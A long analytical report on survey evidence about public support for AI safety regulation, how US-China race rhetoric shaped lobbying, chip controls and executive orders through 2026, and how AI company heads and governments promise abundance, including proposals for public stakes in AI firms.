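Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, two Swedish political scientists, avoided some of these difficulties in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* by varying the options at random. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed AI regulations, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

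Each proposal was meant either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to promote AI innovation. The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules and whether the rules would be national or international.

People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation (about 56% compared with 44%). These figures understate the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so people couldn't express a preference between purposes. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

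This is still far below the 80% that Fox News and Gallup found. One reason may be that both proposals were regulations, so choosing innovation didn't mean giving up rules. Gallup's fast option, by contrast, explicitly meant reducing safety rules, which few people would want to be seen choosing. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents also had other features to consider, and some may have chosen an innovation proposal because they liked who would be in charge. The seven-country average also includes countries where the preference for safety was weaker than in the United States.

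Before making the comparisons about warfare, all participants read about AI's risks and possible benefits, including a battlefield advantage. They preferred safety about as strongly in warfare as in the workplace. People evidently didn't stop preferring safety just because military advantage was at stake, though no group read about the advantage without the risks.

Rivalry may have had more influence on opinions about cooperation. People in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, in which people's opinions reflect their country's competitive position. The study included only two leading AI powers, so it is hard to separate the effect of competition from the other ways the United States and China differ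 from the other five countries.

Respondents with advanced education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs also preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else. Legislators and company heads tend to come from this group, so a poll of the general public may overstate support for safety among decision-makers.

### Expected benefits and the demand for rules

Americans who expect more good from AI are less likely to want more regulation. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens through the research company SSRS. The center asked them what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it.

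| Expected effect of AI | Government has done too little |
|---|---|
| Very negative | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
| Very positive | 43% |

Only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, expected a very positive effect, so the true figure for such optimists could be from about 30% to 56%, still well below 83%. Another 53% of them thought the amount of regulation was about right, so only about 4% could have said there was too much. The most hopeful Americans are mostly content with the present rules or want more of them.

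Gallup found a similar pattern with trust. Among people who wanted to keep safety rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of the few who preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible.

The 40-point gap in the Annenberg survey is much larger than the effect of hopeful messages in experiments, where support for regulation fell slightly or not at all. The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed only what people had just read. People who expect great benefits from AI probably differ from pessimists in many other ways, such as their jobs, political party and trust in companies.

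The causation could also run the other way. People who think the government already has AI under control have good reason to expect it to turn out well. If their optimism comes from satisfaction with the rules, a speech about abundance might do little to change their opinion of those rules.

People also find the promise of abundance more believable in medicine than in economics. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 19% expected the same for the economy and 14% for household utility costs. Expecting medical benefits evidently doesn't stop people from wanting the government to do more, since 65% of all respondents thought it had done too little about AI, and at least 22% must have held both views.

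Many people also doubt that everyone would share in the gains from AI. Pew found that 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected it to narrow it. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 44% expected AI to increase income inequality and 20% expected it to reduce it. These doubts may help to explain why focus groups disbelieved promises of plenty for all when Engagious tested them.

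### Optimism in China and the United States

Chinese people report far more enthusiasm for AI than Americans do. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which Stanford University's AI Index reported the following year, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

China was among the countries with the highest support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, despite the country's optimism about AI. This suggests that optimism doesn't make people oppose rules. But Chinese respondents' preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may place more value on growth from technology. Chinese respondents may thus want the government to regulate AI without slowing it down.

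Chinese respondents may also understand "regulation" differently from Americans. Americans who say that AI needs regulation are often asking the government to do more. In China, the state already promotes AI and controls how companies use it, so agreeing that AI needs regulation can express approval of existing policy. Chinese respondents preferred rules from the government to rules from technology firms, which fits this reading.

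Chinese polls in general warrant caution. Online surveys, such as those by Ipsos and by Lundgren and Tallberg, tend to miss people who are poor, old or rural, and these people may have benefited less from AI. Lundgren and Tallberg matched their samples to each population by age, gender and education, but matching can't correct for every difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

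Respondents may also hide their opinions. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) compared direct questions about the Communist Party with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Only half of them see a list that includes the sensitive statement, so researchers can estimate how many agree with it without learning any individual's answer. Support for the party was above 90% when the researchers asked directly and between 50% and 70% when they used lists.

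People probably feel freer to criticise a chatbot than the party, so the same correction wouldn't apply to AI. But the government has made AI a national priority, so some people may think it wise to sound enthusiastic. Even if Chinese optimism were 20 points lower than the Ipsos figure, it would still be well above the American level.

### From opinions to their causes

The polls took place after years of public talk about an AI race and AI's benefits, and none recorded how much of it each person had heard. A Republican who values the American lead may have learned to do so from Donald Trump's speeches, or she may have voted for him because she already cared about national strength. Politicians also study polls, so they may talk about a race because voters like the idea.

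RAND surveyed people in the spring of 2025, before the White House published its plan for winning the AI race that July, so the plan can't have caused the agreement that RAND found. Earlier speeches by Republicans and Democrats might have. RAND also found that people who were more familiar with AI put more value on American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND inferred that many Americans want their country to lead because AI offers opportunities, and that their fear of Chinese leadership comes from their wider view of China. If so, some of the support for "winning" has more to do with AI's benefits than with a rival.

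Comparing answers to different poll questions doesn't isolate the effect of wording, since the respondents, the month and the policy usually change too. None of the newer American polls reports a randomised comparison like Zhang and Dafoe's in 2018.

Many answers may also be easy to change. In the Pew survey, a third of adults weren't sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. People without a settled opinion may answer differently when the question is worded differently.

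Strong fears about AI do not necessarily make it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a magazine. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and only about 2% did both. A legislator who votes against safety rules that 80% of the public supports may therefore lose very few votes, while a company or donor that strongly opposes the rules has many ways to pressure legislators.

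## How race language has been used in lawmaking, lobbying and diplomacy

Since 2018, technology executives, military suppliers, officials and even people worried about AI catastrophe have told American politicians that the country must stay ahead of China in AI. They have used this argument to ask for lighter regulation, bigger defence budgets, tighter limits on chip exports and, later, looser ones. They often got what they wanted, but many of them also had money, connections and other arguments, so their success doesn't prove that race language was the reason.

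The fullest history of this lobbying is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. One of the four drew on it to write *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* for Transformer. The authors think the race narrative is largely false and harmful, and Transformer's main funder is a foundation that also funded some of the research groups in this history. Readers can easily check the quotations in both pieces, but not the claims about who influenced whom.

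### From a Senate hearing to chip controls

American fears of losing to China in AI date largely from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that in the same year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

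Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat" and that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but it had already failed to pass one for years and would probably have failed again if he had never mentioned China.

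Military suppliers wanted the government to do more. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that either America would own AI or its adversaries would. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

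The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise it, gave the argument official backing. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended more public money for AI research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funds rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of a fivefold increase.

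In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Some of the people behind the controls had backgrounds in AI risk, including Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission and, before that, at Oxford on threats to humanity's survival. After OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, senior officials increasingly feared that AGI was near and that whichever country built it first would dominate permanently. Axios reporters who interviewed them concluded that the administration's whole approach was meant to stop China "beating us to the AI punch".

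These officials did not conclude that they had to give up safety rules. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) points out that Biden's 2023 executive order made AI companies share safety test results with the government. Chip controls could even help safety in principle, because a country with a bigger lead has more time for precautions. But this helps only if the country's companies spend the extra time on safety, and those companies were also racing each other.

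### Two ideas of winning

Officials under Donald Trump used the idea of a race to argue for selling chips to China. David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. By this reasoning, restricting China's access to chips seems less urgent if AGI is not near, and each chip that an American company doesn't sell gives a Chinese competitor an opportunity.

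Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stood to gain from this definition. It had designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's restrictions, but Trump's Commerce Department blocked its sale to China. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Trump dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him personally. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. In December 2025, the administration also agreed to let Nvidia export the more powerful H200.

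Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by contrast, wanted tighter controls, warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. He and Huang both invoked American leadership, but Amodei was referring to a race to build powerful AI, while Huang was referring to a race to spread technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its chip restrictions again in November 2026.

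### California's safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. Before the legislature passed the bill, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The campaigners won, but Newsom did not cite their argument about China. He may have found it persuasive without saying so, or he may have worried about an industry that brings California a great deal of money.

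A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The warnings about China had continued, so they were evidently not enough to block every safety law.

### The Action Plan and state laws

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed American investors and officials. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised to undo Biden's rules before R1 existed, so the argument about a race with China can only have justified a decision he had already made.

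The White House then invited comments on a national AI plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google used milder language, describing a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions.

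The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025 and began its summary of the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the plan, officials promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres and discourage states from regulating AI. They also promised to test advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. The White House therefore treated some safety work as part of winning the race and some as an obstacle to it.

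In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Abiri reports that supporters of the moratorium warned of losing the AI arms race to China without it. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race that year, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

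The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Many of the senators who voted against it also wanted America to beat China, but some Republicans thought that states should remain free to protect children and artists. The China argument had powerful backers and a sympathetic president, but it did not outweigh this concern, which voters could easily picture.

Trump next tried to act without Congress. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) describes how he signed an executive order in front of reporters in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. Trump said that AI was a strategic priority and that companies needed one central source of approval. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor, predicted that the order would fail in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so states could keep passing AI laws.

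The order came in the same week as the decision on H200 chips, and the hosts of Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* discussed the two together. The president was telling states that their laws would help China while allowing China to buy better American chips. His advisers could reconcile these policies because both helped American companies sell more. But someone who feared that China would reach AGI first would have had reason to object to the chip sales.

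### The order that Trump postponed in May 2026

Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, trace the push for Trump's next major AI order to fears of cyberattacks. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos, that was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company refused to release it to the public. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it.

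Most of the draft concerned the government's own computer defences. In one section, the drafters invited developers to voluntarily give officials access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release, and expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a milder federal response to the risk is hard to imagine.

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. It looks like a clear case of race talk stopping a safety measure, since the president himself gave the race as his reason. However, journalists heard several other explanations:

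- Sacks, by then a former adviser, telephoned Trump that morning. According to Pigman, he warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. He had also started to worry the night before that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory.
- Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credits lobbying by Musk and Zuckerberg as well as Sacks. Musk denied this, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.
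- A source told the reporters of Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".
- According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some people familiar with the plans said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

Trump also cited jobs as a reason for delaying the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, quotes him as saying that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that the order could have been "a blocker". Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) lists Sacks's objections as harm to innovation and American companies, a delay in AI's benefits, and the race with China. A president who disliked regulation could have accepted any of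 these other arguments without the one about the race.

On 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed the order in private. It let the government see a model up to 30 days, instead of 90, before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. In the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls the order "practically the same document". Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also found it nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May.

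The opponents therefore gained a short delay and a shorter review period. Even the shorter review period may have had little to do with China, because companies had already been asking for a 14-day limit.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also uses the language of leadership. In it, Trump says America leads the world in AI partly because it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. He then sets up a process for the government to examine powerful models. The praise for light regulation may have made this process easier for his supporters to accept.

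The administration made less progress over the summer. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for an industry body that would have supervised the most advanced developers. In September, after Amodei and other company heads called for a slower pace, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, and he replied that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he conceded that some regulation was necessary, without giving details, and suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" as long as the country did not lose its edge.

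### Whether another argument would have worked

Mentioning China may help to get politicians' attention, but it doesn't guarantee their votes. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America and a critic of the race narrative (unlike David Sacks), told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If that were true, the ten-year moratorium would have become law.

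Companies that want less regulation can also argue against it without invoking a rival. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* describes research on how large AI companies influence governments, which found that the dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are "red tape". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* finds the same argument in Washington, and notes that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months.

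At Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, Altman also defended American AI development by talking about small businesses, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Another speaker warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. This is nearly the reverse of the usual race argument, which is that rules would put America behind because China won't have any. Speakers could apparently cite China to oppose regulation whether they thought China regulated AI too much or too little.

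Rivalry can support either side of other policies too:

| Policy | How rivalry supports it | How rivalry counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting chip sales to China | China could use the chips to catch up | China would develop its own chips and depend less on America |
| Examining models before release | Enemies could exploit weaknesses that nobody had found | American companies might release their models later |
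| Talking to China about AI safety | An accident between armed rivals could start a war | The rival might gain a say over the rules |

Because the race argument can easily support either side of a policy debate, something else must decide the outcome, such as a company's interests or a president's instincts. The technology industry also had plenty of influence through donations. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million. Donors who gave this much would probably have got a hearing whatever they said about China.

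The race argument was probably most important for policies that no other argument would have won enough support for. Few American politicians would have stopped American companies from selling chips abroad just because AI is risky, and the case for export controls was always about what China would do with the chips. The same is largely true of military spending. Deregulation had several other arguments for it, so removing the race argument might have changed very little.

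Even there, race language might have won over some people whom a business argument would not. A senator who distrusts technology companies has little sympathy for their compliance costs, but may not want to help China. Researchers could look for such cases by interviewing legislators or comparing what companies say in countries that don't see themselves as leading the race. So far, the evidence comes mostly from public speeches and anonymous officials, and speakers and officials both have reasons to present a decision in a certain way.

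### The case for the race argument

Some people who warn about China, not all of them lobbyists, think that losing the AI race would itself be a safety disaster. An authoritarian government with the most capable AI could use it to watch its citizens, suppress dissent and threaten other countries. In Paris in 2025, Vance said that authoritarian regimes had already used stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. American voters and courts have at least some power over American companies but none over Chinese ones. On this view, a safety law would not protect anyone if it let China take the lead.

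Amodei suggested in 2024 that democracies should build AI quickly together and limit their rivals' access to chips. Once ahead, and backed by superior military strength, they could offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for political change. He also wants strict testing at home, which can be compatible with this plan.

Abiri accepts that AI poses real national security problems but denies that deregulation solves them. He points out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so any lead gained through weaker rules may vanish within months. He argues that weaker rules meanwhile leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation, could later put biological weapons within many people's reach, and would eventually encourage companies to release AGI that nobody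 can control.

The shrinking gap weakens the claim that a lead will last, but it also suggests that the competition is close, and in the formal models a close competitor makes the leader cut corners on safety. Abiri's claim that good regulation often helps innovation is also uncertain for AI because, as he notes, much of the research concerns environmental rules. A law on car emissions sets a target for engineers, but nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe.

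Frazier and Rozenshtein give the competition more weight. They call a 90-day review "a real cost in a fast-moving race" but still think it is worthwhile, for reasons that could persuade someone who cares only about winning. Large businesses may hesitate to use new models if they can't tell whether the models are secure, so testing could speed up the spread of American AI. If a dangerous model caused a serious attack, a frightened government might also impose much clumsier rules.

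Rivalry with China has probably helped to preserve some testing under an administration that dislikes regulation. The Commerce Department signed agreements with leading developers to test models before release, and the June order built on them. But the immediate cause of the order was Mythos, a model that could break into banks and would have been alarming even if China had had no AI industry.

### China's aims and its safety advocates

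Whether the race argument is honest depends partly on whether China is trying to reach AGI first. Transformer sets out the evidence that it is not. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Under the plan, the government aims to spread AI through existing industries, which it hopes will raise growth and help with an ageing population. China's chief economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries could benefit from at once. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a national AGI project would require.

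Chinese scientists disagree about the route to AGI as well. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Limited resources may partly explain these views. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that relying entirely on computing power makes little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money.

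Some evidence suggests that China may be racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. In its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths" for AGI. The wording is cautious, but it is a new sign of official interest. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, also cite a news report with the headline that China "is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

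Spending comparisons are less informative than they look. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, but a company that can't buy the best chips might spend less even if it wanted to race. Public plans are also incomplete evidence, since a government would leave a secret AGI programme out of them. On the fairest reading, China competes hard in AI but has not, as far as outsiders can tell, organised itself around reaching AGI first. The claim that "China is racing us" may therefore be true of commercial competition but not of AGI.

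American race language may also hinder people in China who want safety rules. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. A Chinese official who proposed a delay could now face the same objection as an American one.

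This is one person's remark, made public by a critic of the race narrative. The broader record is less discouraging. China's government continued to call for international AI rules after the Action Plan, and the Chinese public strongly supports regulation. American hostility to global rules may even have given China more reason to present itself as the responsible power. But the participant was talking about a government slowing its own companies, which is a much bigger sacrifice than calling for international rules.

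Americans who favour cooperation have met similar resistance. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project said lawmakers calling for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". Within months, he was speaking for the administration about an AI agreement with China.

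### The summits of 2026

The United States and China began talks well before these arguments. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States was restricting chip exports to China throughout this period, so neither rivalry nor talk of it prevented negotiation.

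Trump met Xi three times in 2026. After the second meeting, in Washington in September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

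The US and Chinese governments remained far apart on AI regulation. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This went beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders took different positions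 on wider rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Race language didn't block every agreement. The president said "whoever wins AI wins" on 13 September, but agreed to an incident channel less than two weeks later. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

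It is harder to tell whether race language delayed these agreements. Nearly two years passed between the nuclear understanding and the incident channel. The Action Plan came out in that time, but there was also a change of president and a trade dispute, and either could have held up AI talks even if nobody had mentioned a race. Trade may have eventually sped things up. At Shenzhen the leaders also discussed about $60 billion in tariff cuts and an extension of their trade truce, and a modest promise about AI was an easy addition to a broader deal.

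The rivalry probably helped bring about the talks. Countries that don't fear each other have little need for a crisis line, and a warning that AI could cause an accidental war is more persuasive when two armed powers are competing to use it. That warning modestly reduced support for military AI in the 2018 survey experiment. But its effect depends on people fearing the competition, and Trump mostly described the competition as something America was winning.

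The content of the agreements is a better clue to the influence of race thinking than their timing. A government can report an incident, or keep a human in charge of a missile strike, without delaying its next model. Neither Trump nor Xi accepted limits on training more powerful systems or inspections of data centres, which could have made one side fall behind. But Trump's dislike of regulation would explain his refusal just as well, and Xi has not publicly offered to slow Chinese companies either.

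## How promises of abundance have been used in company and government argument

Company heads have promised abundance while asking for anything from safety research to more power stations. Some say a good future depends on safety, which gives their audience a reason to accept precautions, while others say the benefits outweigh the dangers. Governments have made similar promises at the international AI summits, where the main subject changed from safety to opportunity between 2023 and 2026.

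### What company heads promise and ask for

| Speaker | Promise | Request | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2024 essay | Cures for most diseases and fast growth in poor countries | Work on AI's risks, a lead for democracies, help for poor countries | A condition |
| Sam Altman, 2024 essay | Superintelligence, perhaps within a few thousand days, and prosperity for all | More chips and energy | A cost to weigh |
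| Sam Altman, 2025 essay | Intelligence that costs almost nothing | Alignment, then wide access to superintelligence | A condition |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 interviews | "Radical abundance" | International cooperation | A condition |
| Elon Musk, remarks in 2023 and 2024 | "Universal high income" | Little that is specific | A cost to weigh |
| OpenAI, 2026 policy paper | A stake in AI's growth for every citizen | New taxes, more energy, audits of the most advanced models | A task alongside growth |

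Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the closest link between abundance and safety, calling AI's risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. Amodei had previously said little about the benefits, partly because he expected market forces to deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks, and partly because he worried about sounding like a propagandist. He wrote the essay because he thought people needed hope as well as fear.

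If the benefits are coming anyway, an hour spent preventing a disaster is worth more than an hour spent speeding up development. The cost-of-delay argument starts from the same promised cures but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

However, Amodei also names regulation as an obstacle. He thinks that clinical trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy, and that regulations or misplaced fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. A reader could, without contradiction, want stricter tests for AI models and quicker ones for medicines, but could also conclude that regulators are the main problem.

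His hopes for poor countries are just as ambitious. In what he calls a dream scenario, their economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, 20% growth gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so even at that rate only the slower end of his range is realistic.

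Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, and he proposes using abundance to help democracies win. Democracies would take the lead and then share the benefits, a plan he likens to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. A rival that has to stop competing before it gets a share may not feel that there is enough for everyone. A coalition that has to scale up quickly also has less time for the work on risks that Amodei considers decisive. His later essay is mostly about those risks, as Zvi explains in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

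Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) mainly argues for building more AI infrastructure. He warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would be a scarce resource that people fought wars over and that mostly served the rich. He admitted that the effects would not all be positive, but thought the benefits were so great that people owed it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he suggested solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. That order makes safety a condition for wide access, but he wrote in the same essay that the takeoff had already started.

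Hassabis expects radical abundance only if people develop AI safely, and he considers sharing the gains fairly more of a political question. Musk talked about a universal high income with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, just after the first AI safety summit. In March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20% and said the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one.

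Any speaker can add "if we get it right" to a forecast without committing to anything. The condition means more when the speaker says who has to do what and accepts a delay if it isn't done.

### A public share in AI companies

OpenAI was more specific in a twelve-page paper released on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The company proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It did not specify where the fund's money would come from. Gardels quotes OpenAI's principle that "as capability scales, safety must scale with it" in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

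Taken literally, that principle would mean slowing down whenever safety fell behind. OpenAI's safety proposals are narrower, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. They include audits for a few companies with the most advanced models, a system for reporting accidents and near misses, and plans for containing dangerous models that have already spread. These measures could be useful, but none would make a company wait for safety to catch up. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants to people who want to develop them.

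The proposal soon became part of a wider argument about ownership. In June 2026, Donald Trump planned to discuss giving Americans shares in AI companies, although Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed. A month later, OpenAI was reported to have discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, linked this to worries about conflicts of interest in regulation. The Fulcrum estimates that if the other leading companies also gave the government such a stake, it would own about $800 billion in shares.

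Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders under which the government would take half of each leading AI company and pay citizens 5% a year. The article puts the combined value of the four leading developers at $7.7 trillion, which would make half of them worth $3.85 trillion. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* gives an estimate of $7 trillion for the public's stake in the largest AI companies.

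A simple calculation shows what these plans would pay if each fund distributed 5% of its value every year among roughly 340 million Americans.

| Plan | Value of the public's shares | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone gives 5% | $42.5 billion | About $6 |
| All the leading companies give 5% | $800 billion | About $120 |
| Sanders's bill | $3.85 trillion to $7 trillion | About $570 to $1,030 |

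None of these payments is close to a universal high income. In a 2021 essay, Altman imagined paying every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. Gardels recounts that Altman wanted large companies to hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. A single gift of 5% equals only about two years of that levy. The payments would grow if AI made the companies far more valuable, but they could also shrink. Prospect points out that Nvidia invests in companies that use the money to buy its chips, which makes it hard to tell how much of the boom is real.

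Like the Windfall Clause, a public fund could make people more confident that they will share in AI's success. But this kind of fund gives Americans nothing to offer a Chinese competitor, and it reduces the incentive to race only if decision-makers care how the money is divided.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

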